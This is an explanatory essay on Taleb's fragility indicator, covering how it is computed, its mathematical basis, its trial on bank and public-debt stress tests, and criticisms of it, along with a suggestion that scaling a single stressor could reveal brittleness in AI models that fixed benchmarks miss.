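# Scaling one stressor or running fixed scenarios: Taleb's fragility indicator and the testing of AI systems

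## What is the difference between scaling one stressor and running a fixed set of scenarios?

A stress test estimates how a system would fare under conditions much worse than normal. Bank regulators have run such tests routinely since the financial crisis of 2007–09, usually by estimating what one imagined recession would do to every large bank. People who evaluate artificial intelligence do something comparable when they give many AI models the same set of questions and publish the scores. In 2012 Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about probability and rare events, argued with several co-authors that bank stress tests leave out important information about how fast the damage grows when the shock gets a little bigger. They proposed a simple indicator to measure that growth for banks and government debt. Whether it also works for AI models is an open question.

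### Bank stress tests and AI benchmarks

A bank stress test consists of a scenario, a model that translates the scenario into losses, a resulting capital ratio for each bank, and a minimum that the ratio should not fall below. For example, the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 large American banks against a severe global recession in which unemployment rises to 10 percent, output falls by 4.6 percent from peak to trough, and prices fall by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares. It feeds the scenario into its own economic models, together with data that the banks supply about their finances.

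The main output is the ratio of a bank's common equity (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) to its assets, weighted by risk. Across the 32 banks this ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, and every bank stayed above the required minimum of 4.5 percent. The results normally also help determine how much extra capital each bank must hold, so a bank has reason to care about its result even when it is in no danger of failing.

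An AI benchmark is simpler. Its makers collect a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or requests a model should refuse, and set a rule for marking the answers. A developer or an outside evaluator runs a model on all the tasks and reports a score, often the percentage of correct answers. Every model gets the same tasks, so the scores can be used to rank models, but there is usually no official pass mark.

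A benchmark runs the AI model itself, whereas a bank stress test runs a mathematical simulation of the bank, because nobody can put a real bank through a recession just to test it. The quality of the stress test's result is therefore limited by how well the simulation represents the bank.

Still, both are fixed suites, sets of scenarios or questions chosen in advance and applied alike to every system. The banking suites tend to be very small. In a 2012 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, Taleb, Canetti and colleagues noted that the most prominent American and European stress tests of the time used only a baseline scenario and one adverse scenario. AI benchmarks may contain thousands of items. Fixed suites are appealing because they make results comparable. If each bank faced a different recession, nobody could tell whether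 a better result reflected a stronger bank or a milder recession.

A scaled test applies one stressor to one system at several increasing doses. A stressor is a source of harm or difficulty whose strength an evaluator can vary, such as falling GDP, a longer input or a tighter deadline, and the dose is its strength in a given run. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, give the example of a bank that has reported how a 15 percent fall in the stock market would affect it. They would ask the bank to redo the calculation for falls of 10 and 20 percent. If moving from 15 to 20 percent hurts the bank more than moving from 15 to 10 percent helps it, they conclude that its risk grows as the shocks get larger, even if the 15 percent result looked safe.

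A regulator who invents a new scenario every year does not seem to end up with a scaled test, even after many years. Between the Federal Reserve's 2025 and 2026 tests, the imagined fall in output shrank from 7.8 to 4.6 percent, while the fall in commercial property prices grew from 30 to 39 percent. The banks' loan books also grew, and ten more banks took part. Because so much changed at once, and in different directions, comparing the two years' results cannot isolate how a somewhat worse recession would affect the same bank.

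### One large stone, or the same weight in pebbles

Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, illustrates why the dose matters with a story from the rabbinical literature. A king in a rage swears to crush his son with a large stone, then regrets the oath but cannot break it. An adviser suggests smashing the stone into pebbles and pelting the son with those. The total weight is the same, but the son survives, because a stone of twice the weight does more than twice the harm. Similarly, one car crash at 50 miles per hour does more damage than ten crashes at five.

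This also happens in finance. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a rogue trader's positions and sold roughly $70 billion of stock index futures within three days, which pushed prices down. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion each, spread over weeks or months, would have cost the bank far less in total.

Plotting the outcome against the dose gives a response curve. The outcome can be anything the evaluator cares about, such as a bank's capital, a model's accuracy or how often a model misbehaves. The level is the outcome at one dose, which is what an ordinary stress test or benchmark measures. Curvature describes whether each further unit of stress does more harm than the one before, the same amount, or less. Taleb identifies fragility with the first case, and his letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, defined it as "an accelerating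 sensitivity to a harmful stressor".

A test at one level of stress can give an accurate result without showing curvature, or whether harm accelerates as stress rises. Taleb's drive to Kennedy airport in New York takes about as long at six in the morning as at five, although there are more cars on the road at six. Later in the day, by Taleb's rough figures, 10% more cars can increase the travel time by 50%. Timing the drive only at six would not reveal this.

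An invented example shows what this could mean for AI. Suppose that an evaluator asks two models, A and B, questions about a document, and that the stressor is the length of the document. Their accuracy might look like this:

| Length of document | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 85% | 83% |
| 20 pages | 80% | 80% |
| 30 pages | 75% | 62% |
| 40 pages | 70% | 30% |

Both models would score 80 percent on a benchmark of 20-page documents. But model A loses five points with every ten extra pages, while model B loses three points over the first ten, 18 over the next ten and 32 over the ten after that. Model B is brittle, meaning its performance drops sharply after a modest change in conditions. Adding another thousand 20-page documents would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but would not reveal this difference between the models.

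The evaluator could become suspicious without the 40-page run, because model B loses 18 points with ten extra pages but gains only three with ten fewer. Taleb's fragility indicator, H, expresses that comparison as a single number, the average outcome at a slightly larger and a slightly smaller dose minus the outcome at the dose between them. However, H depends on which doses the evaluator tests. If model B's score had started to fall sharply only at 35 pages, runs at 10, 20 and 30 pages would not have shown it.

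If the benchmark had included equal numbers of 10-, 20- and 30-page documents, model A would have averaged 80 percent and model B 75 percent. Model B's weakness is severe and confined to long documents, but these averages make it look small and general. Someone with the individual results could sort them by length and recover most of the curve, provided that the longer documents did not also have harder questions. So a fixed suite can contain the data for a scaled test, but it usually doesn't hold everything else constant while one thing changes.

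### What Taleb objected to

In their IMF working paper, Taleb and four of the Fund's economists argue that many stress tests produce point estimates (single figures) for very few scenarios, with little attention to what would happen in a slightly more severe one. Losses can "blow up" if the shock is only a little larger than the one the testers chose, and the published figure doesn't show this.

The model used to translate a recession into bank losses can also be wrong. It rests on assumptions and past data, and its estimates are likely to get worse as the imagined shock gets more extreme. This makes the estimated level of losses unreliable even when the scenario is sensible. Taleb and colleagues compare such a model to an inaccurate tape measure, which will give the wrong height for a child but can still show whether the child is growing. They argue that differences between a model's estimates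 can likewise be informative even when the estimates themselves are wrong.

The analogy holds only if the model's errors are reasonably well behaved, and there is some reason to doubt this. The economist David Aikman, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), describes a stress test as a function that turns the severity of a scenario into a loss of capital, in other words a response curve. Aikman argues that the functions regulators use are not credible at the extreme end, where they produce implausibly small losses even as the scenarios become far more severe. If so, increasing the shock inside such a model could produce a reassuringly straight line. Aikman nonetheless recommends something close to scaled testing, in which banks would report how their capital responds to a range of well-defined shocks. Aikman makes this recommendation without using Taleb's mathematics, which counts in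 its favour.

Two papers from the same month make different claims for Taleb's indicator. The IMF paper takes a middle position between scrapping financial models and building better ones, and presents the indicator as "an additional measure of riskiness". Taleb and Douady go much further, stating that their method "outperforms stress testing" and also outperforms value-at-risk, a standard estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. They also describe the stress test as "something that has never worked in history". The IMF paper's more modest claim seems to describe the method better, because the indicator needs a stress test to work on, and Taleb and Douady themselves accept that stress tests reveal hidden exposure if testers repeat them at increasingly severe levels of stress.

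Both versions rest on the view that "while (tail) risk is not measurable, fragility is", as the Bank of England (2016) put it in its summary of a seminar Taleb gave that year. Tail risk is the risk of rare and extreme events. There is too little data to say how likely such an event is, but it may still be possible to find out whether a bank's losses accelerate as conditions get worse.

### A separate complaint: gaming

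Taleb's criticism is often confused with a different one, that institutions will optimise for a test they know. Gaming a test means raising the result without an equal improvement in the property the test is meant to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target.

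Taleb and colleagues make part of this argument, specifically that risk can move to the far side of a known threshold. They describe a regulator who requires banks to hold capital against market moves with a probability of at least 5 percent. The regulator may then miss a trade that goes badly wrong only in an event with a probability of 4 percent. Traders have an incentive to make such trades because they collect bonuses when the trades pay off and do not bear the full losses when they fail.

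Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, warned in his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that publishing the details of the stress test would help banks game it, for instance by temporarily adjusting their balance sheets to look safer. This objection does not depend on thresholds or on the shape of any response curve. The Board adopted the reforms in September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

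The two complaints call for different remedies. Curvature is a problem even where nobody has an incentive to cheat. A porcelain cup that survives a gentle knock may still break at a slightly harder one, and the way to find out is to test at more than one dose. Gaming can occur even when the response curve is straight. If a bank temporarily improves its balance sheet for the test date, its results may improve by the same amount at every dose, so extra doses will not reveal the gaming. Regulators would do better to vary the scenario or keep it secret. The complaints overlap in the trader's case, because risk just beyond a threshold should show up as curvature around it. Taleb and colleagues suggest testing for this in small steps on either side of the 5 percent mark.

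A high benchmark score can mislead if the developer trained the model on material very close to the questions, or if the questions stop just short of the point where the model's performance starts to collapse. Taleb's indicator was designed for the second problem, but using it means giving up much of the breadth of a suite of fixed tasks. Does turning up one stressor on one AI model reveal brittleness that such a suite would miss?

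## How is the fragility indicator computed, and why should curvature reveal fragility?

The fragility indicator takes three runs of the same test. Taleb and colleagues write it as

H = [f(a + Δ) + f(a − Δ)] / 2 − f(a)

In this formula, f is the response curve, so f(a) is the outcome at dose a, for instance a bank's capital ratio after a given loss of output. The central dose, a, normally comes from an existing stress test. Δ (delta) is the size of the step up or down from a. The paper's own tests use steps of one and two mean deviations of the stressor. The mean deviation is the average distance of the stressor's values from their average.

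H is half the difference between what a bank gains from a step towards less stress and what it loses from an equal step towards more. It is zero when the response curve is a straight line, because the gain and loss are then equal, and negative when the loss is bigger.

The meaning of H's sign depends on whether a high outcome is good or bad. More capital is better, so a negative H for a capital ratio means that the bank is fragile. For public debt, where a high figure is bad, a positive H indicates fragility. Taleb uses "antifragile", the opposite of fragile, for something that gains more from a favourable step than it loses from an unfavourable one. H has the same units as the outcome, so comparing a large institution with a small one requires dividing H by something like total capital or, for a country, GDP.

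### The calculation for one bank

The procedure in the IMF paper has five steps:

1. Run the stress test and record the outcome.
2. Construct two more scenarios, one harsher and one milder by the same amount.
3. Compute the outcome in each of them.
4. Put the three outcomes into the formula.
5. Draw conclusions and, if the result points to fragility, repeat the procedure with other shocks or a different Δ.

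The paper works through an example for a large American bank that it calls Bank 1. In the central scenario, growth is close to zero from 2012 to 2016, which leaves output ten percentage points below the forecast. Bank 1 ends up with a Tier 1 ratio of 1.639 percent (Tier 1 capital is common equity plus some similar instruments, here as a share of risk-weighted assets). One mean deviation of output is 1.5 percentage points. If output is lower by that much again, the ratio drops to 0.373 percent, and if output is higher by that much, the ratio is 2.835 percent. So

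H = (0.373 + 2.835) / 2 − 1.639 = 1.604 − 1.639 = −0.035

The harsher scenario leaves Bank 1 with about 1.27 points less capital than the central scenario, and the milder one leaves it with about 1.20 points more. H is therefore negative and the bank counts as fragile, but the difference is only 0.07 points. The bank's capital level is much more alarming, since the central scenario already removes 9.6 points and leaves almost none. Taleb and colleagues reserve the word fragile for cases where H is negative "and significantly so with respect to capital", which leaves the tester to decide what is significant.

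With steps of two mean deviations, H for Bank 1 is −0.141, about four times as large. *Working With Convex Responses* (Taleb and West, 2023), which applies the same formula to cancer treatment, explains why. For small steps, H is approximately half of Δ² multiplied by the curve's second derivative, which measures how quickly its slope changes. (The printed equation has a minus sign where there should be a plus.) Doubling the step therefore roughly quadruples H even though the bank is no more fragile, so values of H can be compared only if the steps are comparable. The approximation is poor for large steps, for which the paper recommends using the three-dose formula directly.

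### Why variation hurts when the curve bends downward

A curve is concave if it bends downward, like an arch, and convex if it bends upward, like a bowl. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the outcomes at several doses on a concave curve is never higher than the outcome at the average dose. On a straight line the two are equal.

Taleb and Douady illustrate this with a government that expects unemployment to average 9 percent over the next three years and therefore forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment has typically moved by about one percentage point over three years. At 8 percent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. If 8 and 10 percent are equally likely, average unemployment is still 9 percent, but the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The government was right about average unemployment and about the deficit at 9 percent, but its forecast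 is 112.5 billion too low because it treated the unemployment rate as certain.

That 112.5 billion is also the size of H, the average error a forecaster makes by using only the central dose when the true dose is equally likely to be one step higher or lower. This is why Taleb and Douady believe one number can indicate both fragility and the damage done by errors in a model's inputs.

By the same inequality, variation can also be beneficial. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (Taleb, 2018) gives the example of a drug whose benefit rises at an increasing rate with the dose. A patient does better with 120 percent of the usual dose followed by 80 percent than with the usual dose twice, and better still with 140 percent followed by 60 percent. This holds only if all the doses lie on the convex part of the curve. Many responses in medicine are S-shaped, with one convex part and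 one concave part, so H can change sign when the central dose moves. Any score with a floor and a ceiling, such as accuracy on a test, may have the same problem.

### From averages to breaking points

Jensen's inequality is about averages, but a bank fails because of one very bad result. Taleb and Douady therefore define fragility by what happens beyond a breaking point. They take an uncertain outcome x with a centre Ω (omega), and a threshold K somewhere below the centre, where the cup breaks or the bank fails. If p(x) is the probability density, which describes how likely the different outcomes are, they need two quantities:

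s = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below Ω

ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, over all x below K

The first, s, is the average shortfall below the centre, with better outcomes counted as zero. It measures how spread out the bad side of the distribution is. The second, ξ (xi), is the part of this shortfall that comes from outcomes beyond the breaking point, K. Fragility at K is the derivative dξ/ds, the rate at which the shortfall beyond K grows as s grows. The idea comes from options trading, where "vega" is the sensitivity of an option's price to volatility.

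Suppose that each year house prices have a 20 percent chance of falling by 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of falling by 12 percent, and otherwise don't fall. Bank A loses one unit of capital for each percentage point of the fall. Bank B loses the same for the first 10 points, but two units for each point after that. Either bank fails if it loses more than 10 units. Now suppose that the housing market becomes more volatile, and both possible falls grow by a tenth, to 5.5 and 13.2 percent.

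| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss before and after (s) | 1.60 → 1.76 | 1.70 → 1.92 |
| Part from losses beyond 10 units (ξ) | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.82 |
| Fragility (change in ξ ÷ change in s) | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Both banks have the same 5 percent chance of failing before and after volatility rises, but more of Bank B's additional losses come from beyond the breaking point. Taleb and Douady prefer this measure to the probability of crossing K because that probability leaves out how bad the consequences are.

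Bank A's losses are proportional to the fall in house prices, so it is exactly as fragile as the housing market. Bank B is more fragile, and the reason is the bend in its response curve. Taleb and Douady use the term "inherited" for fragility that comes from an outside stressor in this way. Their main result, the fragility transfer theorem, identifies when a response curve φ (phi) makes an outcome φ(x) more fragile than the stressor x. For a smooth curve on which worse conditions always mean a worse outcome, this happens if and only if

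∫ W(x) φ″(x) dx < 0, over all x below Ω

Here φ″ is the second derivative, which is negative where the curve is concave, and W is a weight that depends on K and on how the stressor is distributed. (Taleb and Douady also call this weight H, but it is not the fragility indicator.)

The proof divides the stressor's range below the centre into many short stretches and adds up how much each contributes to the stressor's extra shortfall when the spread increases. To get the outcome's extra shortfall, it multiplies each contribution by the slope of the response curve on that stretch before adding them up. If the slope is the same everywhere, the total and the part beyond the breaking point grow in the same proportion, and fragility doesn't change. A concave curve is steeper far from the centre, so it magnifies the contributions from extreme events more than the rest. Integration by parts, a standard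 calculus technique, then turns the statement about slopes into one about changes in slope, which is the condition above.

A second theorem shows that W is positive throughout the tail if the breaking point is far enough from the centre. For a normal distribution whose scale varies, far enough means at least 1.585 standard deviations below the centre. When this condition holds, a response curve that is concave in the tail and straight closer to the centre must increase fragility.

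The theorem gives a mathematical reason to look at curvature, but it doesn't show that a negative H at one dose proves a bank is fragile. The theorem adds up curvature over the whole range below the centre, while H reflects only the curvature between the smallest and largest dose tested. To infer fragility from H, Taleb and Douady assume that the same three-point comparison would have the same sign at every outcome beyond the breaking point. If the curve bends one way in the tested range and the other way further out, H may point in the wrong direction even if the theorem holds.

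### What a bad ruler can show

The tape-measure argument is meant to explain why H should be useful even when the bank's true response curve is unknown. A model's outcome is the true outcome plus an error, so the H calculated from the model is the true H plus the H of the error. H can therefore still have the right sign when the model gets the level of capital wrong. If the model overstates Bank 1's capital by two points in all three runs, the error has no curvature and H is still −0.035. The same is true if the error grows by an equal amount with each step. If the model reports only half of every loss, H shrinks by half but keeps its sign.

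Taleb and colleagues state three conditions in a footnote. The distribution of losses should have a single peak, the model's bias should not change sign, and "higher differences", meaning the differences between differences, should not have opposite signs. Taleb and Douady give a somewhat different list and consider meeting any one of its conditions typically enough. They worry about "paradoxical effects", such as a tail that gets fatter and then thinner as the overall spread increases, which could make the measured fragility too high or dangerously low.

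The last of the three conditions in the footnote is probably the hardest to check. Consider an invented bank and a model that is always too optimistic about it, so that the bias never changes sign:

| Loss of output | True capital ratio | Model's capital ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7.0 | 7.5 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 12% | 1.0 | 3.5 | +2.5 |
| H | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 |

The bank loses two points of capital in the first step and four in the next, so it is clearly fragile. In the model, it loses two points each time. The model's error curves upward by exactly as much as the bank's actual capital curves downward, so H is zero. If the model underestimated the loss in the worst scenario slightly more, the bank would even look antifragile. The example is plausible, since David Aikman has complained of roughly this kind of error, saying that regulators' models produce implausibly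 small losses in extreme scenarios.

The analogy with the child is also loose. Comparing two heights shows whether a child is growing, even if the marks on the tape are unevenly spaced, as long as they are in the right order. But H compares two changes, which is more like finding out whether the child grew faster this year than last year, and for that the spacing of the marks matters. Taleb and West argue that measures based on acceleration cancel much of the imprecision in the underlying estimates. This is true of errors that are constant or grow in a straight line, but not of errors that curve or random errors that differ from run to run.

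### What the tester still has to choose

Taleb and Douady call the indicator "model-free" and "probability free". In his letter to *Nature* responding to Michael Shermer's review of *Antifragile*, Taleb argued that measuring fragility does not require an object's history or statistics, and that the link between fragility and curvature is mathematical rather than empirical.

The link is mathematical but conditional. In his paper on medicine, Taleb claims only that if intermittent fasting is good for people, then the body's response to food is convex, and vice versa. He does not claim that either is true. Similarly, whether a particular bank's response curve bends downward is an empirical question that the mathematics can't answer.

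The formula contains no probabilities, but in practice its inputs depend on models and probabilities. For a bank, f comes from a stress-testing model. In the IMF paper's study of public debt, Δ came from each country's growth between 1981 and 2010. Taleb and colleagues also used three decades of data to estimate that the banks' central scenario had a probability of about 4 percent. It would be fairer to describe H as a calculation that doesn't require a full probability distribution, which is still a considerable advantage when data on extreme events are scarce.

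The tester must also choose the stressor. Taleb and Douady acknowledge that their method cannot detect a variable that the model omits. Their example is an option priced without considering that the other party might default. Fragility rankings can also depend on the breaking point, K. One investment can be more fragile than another for moderate losses but much less fragile for extreme ones.

Even with a perfect model and the right stressor, the result depends on the central dose and the step. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by one point for every 5 percent drop in share prices, from 10 percent after a 5 percent drop to 7 percent after a 20 percent drop. If the drop reaches 22 percent, a guarantee the bank has sold falls due and wipes out its capital.

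| Central drop in share prices | Step | Capital at the smaller, central and larger drop | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 points | 9, 8, 7 | 0 |
| 15% | 10 points | 10, 8, 0 | −3 |
| 20% | 5 points | 8, 7, 0 | −3 |
| 25% | 5 points | 7, 0, 0 | +3.5 |

The first row uses the doses from Taleb and Douady's stock-market example. H is exactly zero, although a slightly larger fall would ruin the bank. H does not depend on anything beyond a + Δ, so the size of the cliff does not affect it. Taleb and Douady also recommend trying falls of 25 and 30 percent, which would reveal this cliff but not one at 35 percent.

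In the last row, the bank has already collapsed at the central dose. More stress cannot make the outcome worse, but less stress would have saved the bank, so H is strongly positive. Someone who looked only at the sign would conclude that a ruined bank was antifragile. Taleb notes in the medical paper that harm levels off once something is completely broken, so H is safe to interpret only alongside the level of the outcome at the central dose.

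A larger Δ is not always better, because it may span two opposite bends that cancel out. Taleb and colleagues suggest choosing Δ to cover the range where the tester suspects trouble, which works best when the tester already has a good idea of where that is. They also accept that there is no obvious rule for when to stop trying new doses, and warn testers never to claim to know the complete shape of the curve.

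### Objections to the wider theory

Academic reactions to antifragility have been mixed. Aven (2015) concluded in *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications* that the concept makes an important contribution to risk analysis because it draws attention to how risk and performance develop over time and to the need for some variation and risk to improve later. This supports the general concept, but it is not evidence that H gives the right answer for any particular bank.

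Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, were far more critical. They argue that a supposedly antifragile system is designed to profit from a particular stressor and remains vulnerable to others. Their example is the put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price and so gains value when the market falls. Before 2008, many banks bought something similar, credit default swaps, to protect themselves against losses on mortgage securities. The insurer AIG had sold so many of these contracts that it could not pay when the housing market collapsed, and the American government had to rescue it. A buyer who had tested the position only against falling house prices would have found that it gained from them, and would have missed a different stressor, the insurer's default.

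Taleb largely concedes this point in his own papers. Taleb and Douady had already used an insured house as an example of robustness, provided the insurance company poses no risk. More recently, Taleb and West wrote that antifragility applies only to a specific range of variation and "with respect to a single random variable". With that restriction, the AIG case no longer contradicts the definition, but the claim is also much weaker, since a bank that is robust to one stressor might still fail because of another.

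Kovalenko and Sornette also object that Taleb's antifragile systems tend to achieve less than the fragile ones he compares them with. Artisans may cope better with shocks than industry does, but industry produces far more. They suggest that the extreme case of antifragility would be a beggar, who has nothing left to lose. This is an objection to treating antifragility as a goal, and it matters little for H as long as nobody uses H on its own. A bank with almost no capital at any dose would have an H close to zero, but nobody should prefer it to a well-capitalised bank with a slightly negative H.

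Their example of portfolio insurance is harder to answer. In the 1980s many large investors used this strategy, which imitated a put option by automatically selling shares as prices fell. It could work for one investor in a calm market. By October 1987, according to Kovalenko and Sornette, more than a third of American institutional investors were using it, and their combined sales probably made that month's crash much worse. An investor who had calculated H beforehand, at any number of doses, would have measured a response curve that was valid only if other investors were not all selling at the same time.

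## What did the indicator add when it was tried on banks and public debt?

Taleb and colleagues tried H on two existing stress tests, one of 12 large American banks and the other of public debt in seven advanced economies. Among the banks, the weakest by H were often not the weakest by level. However, they did not check whether H or the level better predicted who later got into trouble.

### Twelve banks in one scenario

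The bank test used balance sheets from the end of 2010, updated with data from the first half of 2011, and applied the near-zero growth scenario from the Bank 1 example. House prices fell by a further 20 percent. Trading losses were around 1.5 percent of total assets in 2012 and 1 percent in 2013, depending on how much each bank traded. The banks could cut their lending but not raise new capital from investors.

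Taleb and colleagues then moved each of five stressors by one and two mean deviations in both directions. One mean deviation was:

- 1.5 percentage points of output
- 3.4 percentage points of credit growth
- 0.11 percentage points on the rate of credit losses
- 0.17 percent of total assets for income from sources other than trading
- 0.1 percent of total assets for trading income

Faster credit growth counts as the harsher direction here, because more loans mean more assets for the same capital. The model linked credit growth, credit losses and income to economic growth, so a change in output also affected all three. Finally, the team moved credit growth, credit losses and non-trading income together. This made 24 extra runs for each bank.

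The table shows the ordinary result and H for steps of two mean deviations, all in percentage points of the capital ratio. The paper's ranks are in brackets, where 1 is the worst.

| Bank | Change in capital ratio, central scenario | H for output | H for three stressors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.60 (5) | −0.141 (7) | −2.147 (7) |
| 2 | −13.65 (3) | −0.451 (2) | −12.326 (1) |
| 3 | −8.48 (7) | −0.863 (1) | −6.638 (2) |
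| 4 | −2.82 (9) | −0.230 (4) | −3.362 (4) |
| 5 | −8.90 (6) | 0.000 (10) | −0.082 (11) |
| 6 | −15.07 (2) | −0.025 (8) | −0.685 (10) |
| 7 | −1.61 (10) | −0.162 (6) | −3.139 (5) |
| 8 | −0.56 (11) | 0.000 (9) | −1.040 (9) |
| 9 | +2.27 (12) | +0.001 (11) | −0.012 (12) |
| 10 | −18.62 (1) | −0.293 (3) | −2.602 (6) |
| 11 | −13.31 (4) | +0.097 (12) | −1.670 (8) |
| 12 | −7.63 (8) | −0.216 (5) | −3.756 (3) |

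The indicator is meant to find cases like Bank 7, which would look resilient in an ordinary stress test because it loses only 1.61 points of capital in the central scenario. If the three combined stressors each get worse by two mean deviations, it loses almost 10 points more, but if they improve by the same amount, it regains less than four. Banks 3, 4 and 12 also look worse by H than by their level.

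Bank 6, by contrast, has the second-worst result in the central scenario, but the harsher combination worsens it by only another 3.09 points and the milder one improves it by 1.72. Taleb and colleagues therefore classify the bank as less fragile. That doesn't make it safe, since in the central scenario it loses more capital than Bank 1 had to begin with.

Bank 6's classification also depends on the stressor. Its H for trading income, −0.720, is the most negative of the 12 banks and about five times the size of the next. The combined scenario left out trading income, so a supervisor who relied on that column would have missed the stressor to which Bank 6 was most fragile compared with the other banks.

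### How far the rankings agree

Taleb and colleagues write that "the rank order tends to be consistent across the three measures", with several exceptions. They do not report a correlation, but anyone can calculate one from the ranks in the table. Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between a bank's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares for all n banks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

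The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. The squared differences in rank between the ordinary result and H for output add up to 216, so ρ = 1 − 1,296/1,716, or about 0.25. When H covers the three stressors together, the sum is 242 and the correlation is about 0.15. With only 12 banks, correlations this small are hard to distinguish from zero.

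The paper's description therefore overstates how well the level and H agree. The two H rankings agree closely with each other, with a correlation of 0.87, and Bank 9 is the least or second-least vulnerable bank on every measure. But Bank 11 is fourth worst by level and the least fragile by H for output.

A low correlation between H and the ordinary stress test could mean that H adds information. If H had ranked the banks in the same order as the stress test, there would be little reason to calculate it. But a low correlation alone doesn't show that H contains useful information, because random numbers would also correlate weakly with the stress test.

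If someone had run a single harsher scenario, a supervisor could have got some of the information in H from the loss levels alone. Adding each bank's extra loss from the harsher combination to its loss in the central scenario moves Bank 3 from seventh worst to third and Bank 12 from eighth to fifth, while Bank 6 drops from second to seventh.

Banks 4 and 7 move up by only one place each, to eighth and ninth, because they lost so little in the central scenario. H shows that their losses are speeding up from a low starting point, which the harsher level does not make obvious. The paper does not offer a way to judge whether a supervisor should worry more about these banks than about one that has already lost 15 points.

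### Why some banks looked antifragile

Taleb and colleagues report a positive H for Banks 5, 8, 9 and 11 under the output shock, although only Bank 11's is larger than a hundredth of a point. Their main explanation is that the banks shrink under stress. When loans go bad and a bank lends less, its risk-weighted assets fall along with its capital, which limits how far its capital ratio falls.

For H to be positive, however, a bank has to shrink faster as the stress increases. Suppose its capital is 9, 8 and 7 in the milder, central and harsher runs. If its assets fall steadily, from 95 to 90 to 85, the capital ratios are 9.47, 8.89 and 8.24 percent, and H is about −0.03. If its assets fall to 80 instead of 85 in the harsher run, the last ratio is 8.75 percent and H is about +0.22.

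A positive H of this sort describes the bank's ratio and may not be good news for anyone else, because the bank protects that ratio partly by lending less, which can hurt its customers and the wider economy. The scenario allowed for this by simulating how banks' deleveraging would reduce output.

### Public debt in seven countries

For public debt, the central scenario assumed that growth in 2012–16 would be two percentage points a year below the IMF's forecast of September 2011, which meant almost no growth in most of the seven countries. Taleb and colleagues then raised and lowered growth by one and two mean deviations, based on each country's history. They measured the change in net debt as a percentage of GDP, so a positive H indicates fragility.

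H was positive for all seven countries. At two mean deviations it ranged from 1.1 for Country A to 8.5 for Country G, although the two look similar in the central scenario:

| Change in net debt, percentage points of GDP | Country A | Country G |
|---|---|---|
| Central scenario | +26.2 | +23.7 |
| Further change if growth is two mean deviations lower | +28.6 | +80.1 |
| Further change if growth is two mean deviations higher | −26.4 | −63.1 |
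| H | 1.1 | 8.5 |

Judged by the level alone, Country A is in a slightly worse position. But if growth in Country G is equally likely to be two mean deviations above or below the central scenario, a forecast based only on that scenario will be too low by an average of 8.5 percent of GDP. Taleb and colleagues suggest that a country with this kind of fragility may have less room to run deficits in a downturn.

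Country G's H is 7.7 times Country A's mostly because a typical growth shock moves its debt further, not because its response curve bends that much more sharply. The same number of mean deviations moves Country G's debt about 2.6 times as far as Country A's. H grows roughly with the square of the step, so steps 2.6 times as large along the same curve would make H about 6.8 times as large. The ordinary results for the harsher scenario also show how far a typical growth shock moves Country G's debt.

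The positive sign is also largely to be expected, because debt is measured against GDP, and the ratio rises by more with each equal fall in GDP. If a country owes 100 and its GDP is 90, 100 or 110, its debt is 111, 100 or 91 percent of GDP, which gives an H of about 1 without any crisis or bad policy. Several years of low growth compound the effect. The differences between countries are more informative than the finding that all seven are fragile.

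H may be too low for the most indebted countries. The paper describes how a debt spiral can start when higher debt raises a government's borrowing costs, which then add to the debt. But its debt model assumes that governments take no corrective action and holds interest rates fixed when growth changes. H therefore could not detect this spiral, which is one of the main reasons to expect debt to accelerate.

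### A test of the bank or of the model?

In the bank model, by contrast, the designers built in some of the curvature. They assumed that a bank's funding costs rise faster as its capital gets low, and that a profitable bank keeps 60 percent of its net income as capital, while a loss reduces capital by the full amount. If a bank earns 10 in the milder run, breaks even in the central run and loses 10 in the harsher one, its capital changes by +6, 0 and −10. H is then −2, even though the bank's income falls in a straight line.

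Taleb and colleagues cite empirical evidence for both assumptions, and real banks may well behave this way. If they do, H can help by showing which banks the assumptions affect most. But the sign of H is not independent evidence that the assumptions are right. Taleb and colleagues accept a version of this point in a footnote. They count it as a strength that H can reveal curvature nobody deliberately put into the model, which may turn out to be "either a true non-linearity, or a need to refine the model". A supervisor cannot tell from H alone which of the two it is.

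Bank 2 loses 13.65 points of capital in the central scenario and another 33.65 when the three stressors get worse by two mean deviations. No large bank has 47 points of capital to lose, and a real one would have failed or needed a rescue long before then. Bank 2 ranks as the most fragile bank largely because the model keeps subtracting capital after that point.

In finance, H measures the curvature of a model of the bank. How much we can learn about the bank itself from H depends on how well the model captures the effects of extreme stress, which is where Taleb and colleagues trust the models least.

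### No check against what happened next

Taleb and colleagues did not check whether banks with a very negative H did worse in a later crisis than their ordinary stress test results suggested, though that would be the obvious test of the indicator. Outsiders can't check either, because the banks and countries are anonymous and can't be matched to later events. The scenario also didn't come true, since the American economy kept growing between 2012 and 2016. A researcher could still calculate H from balance sheets for the end of 2006 and compare it with what happened to the same banks in 2007–09.

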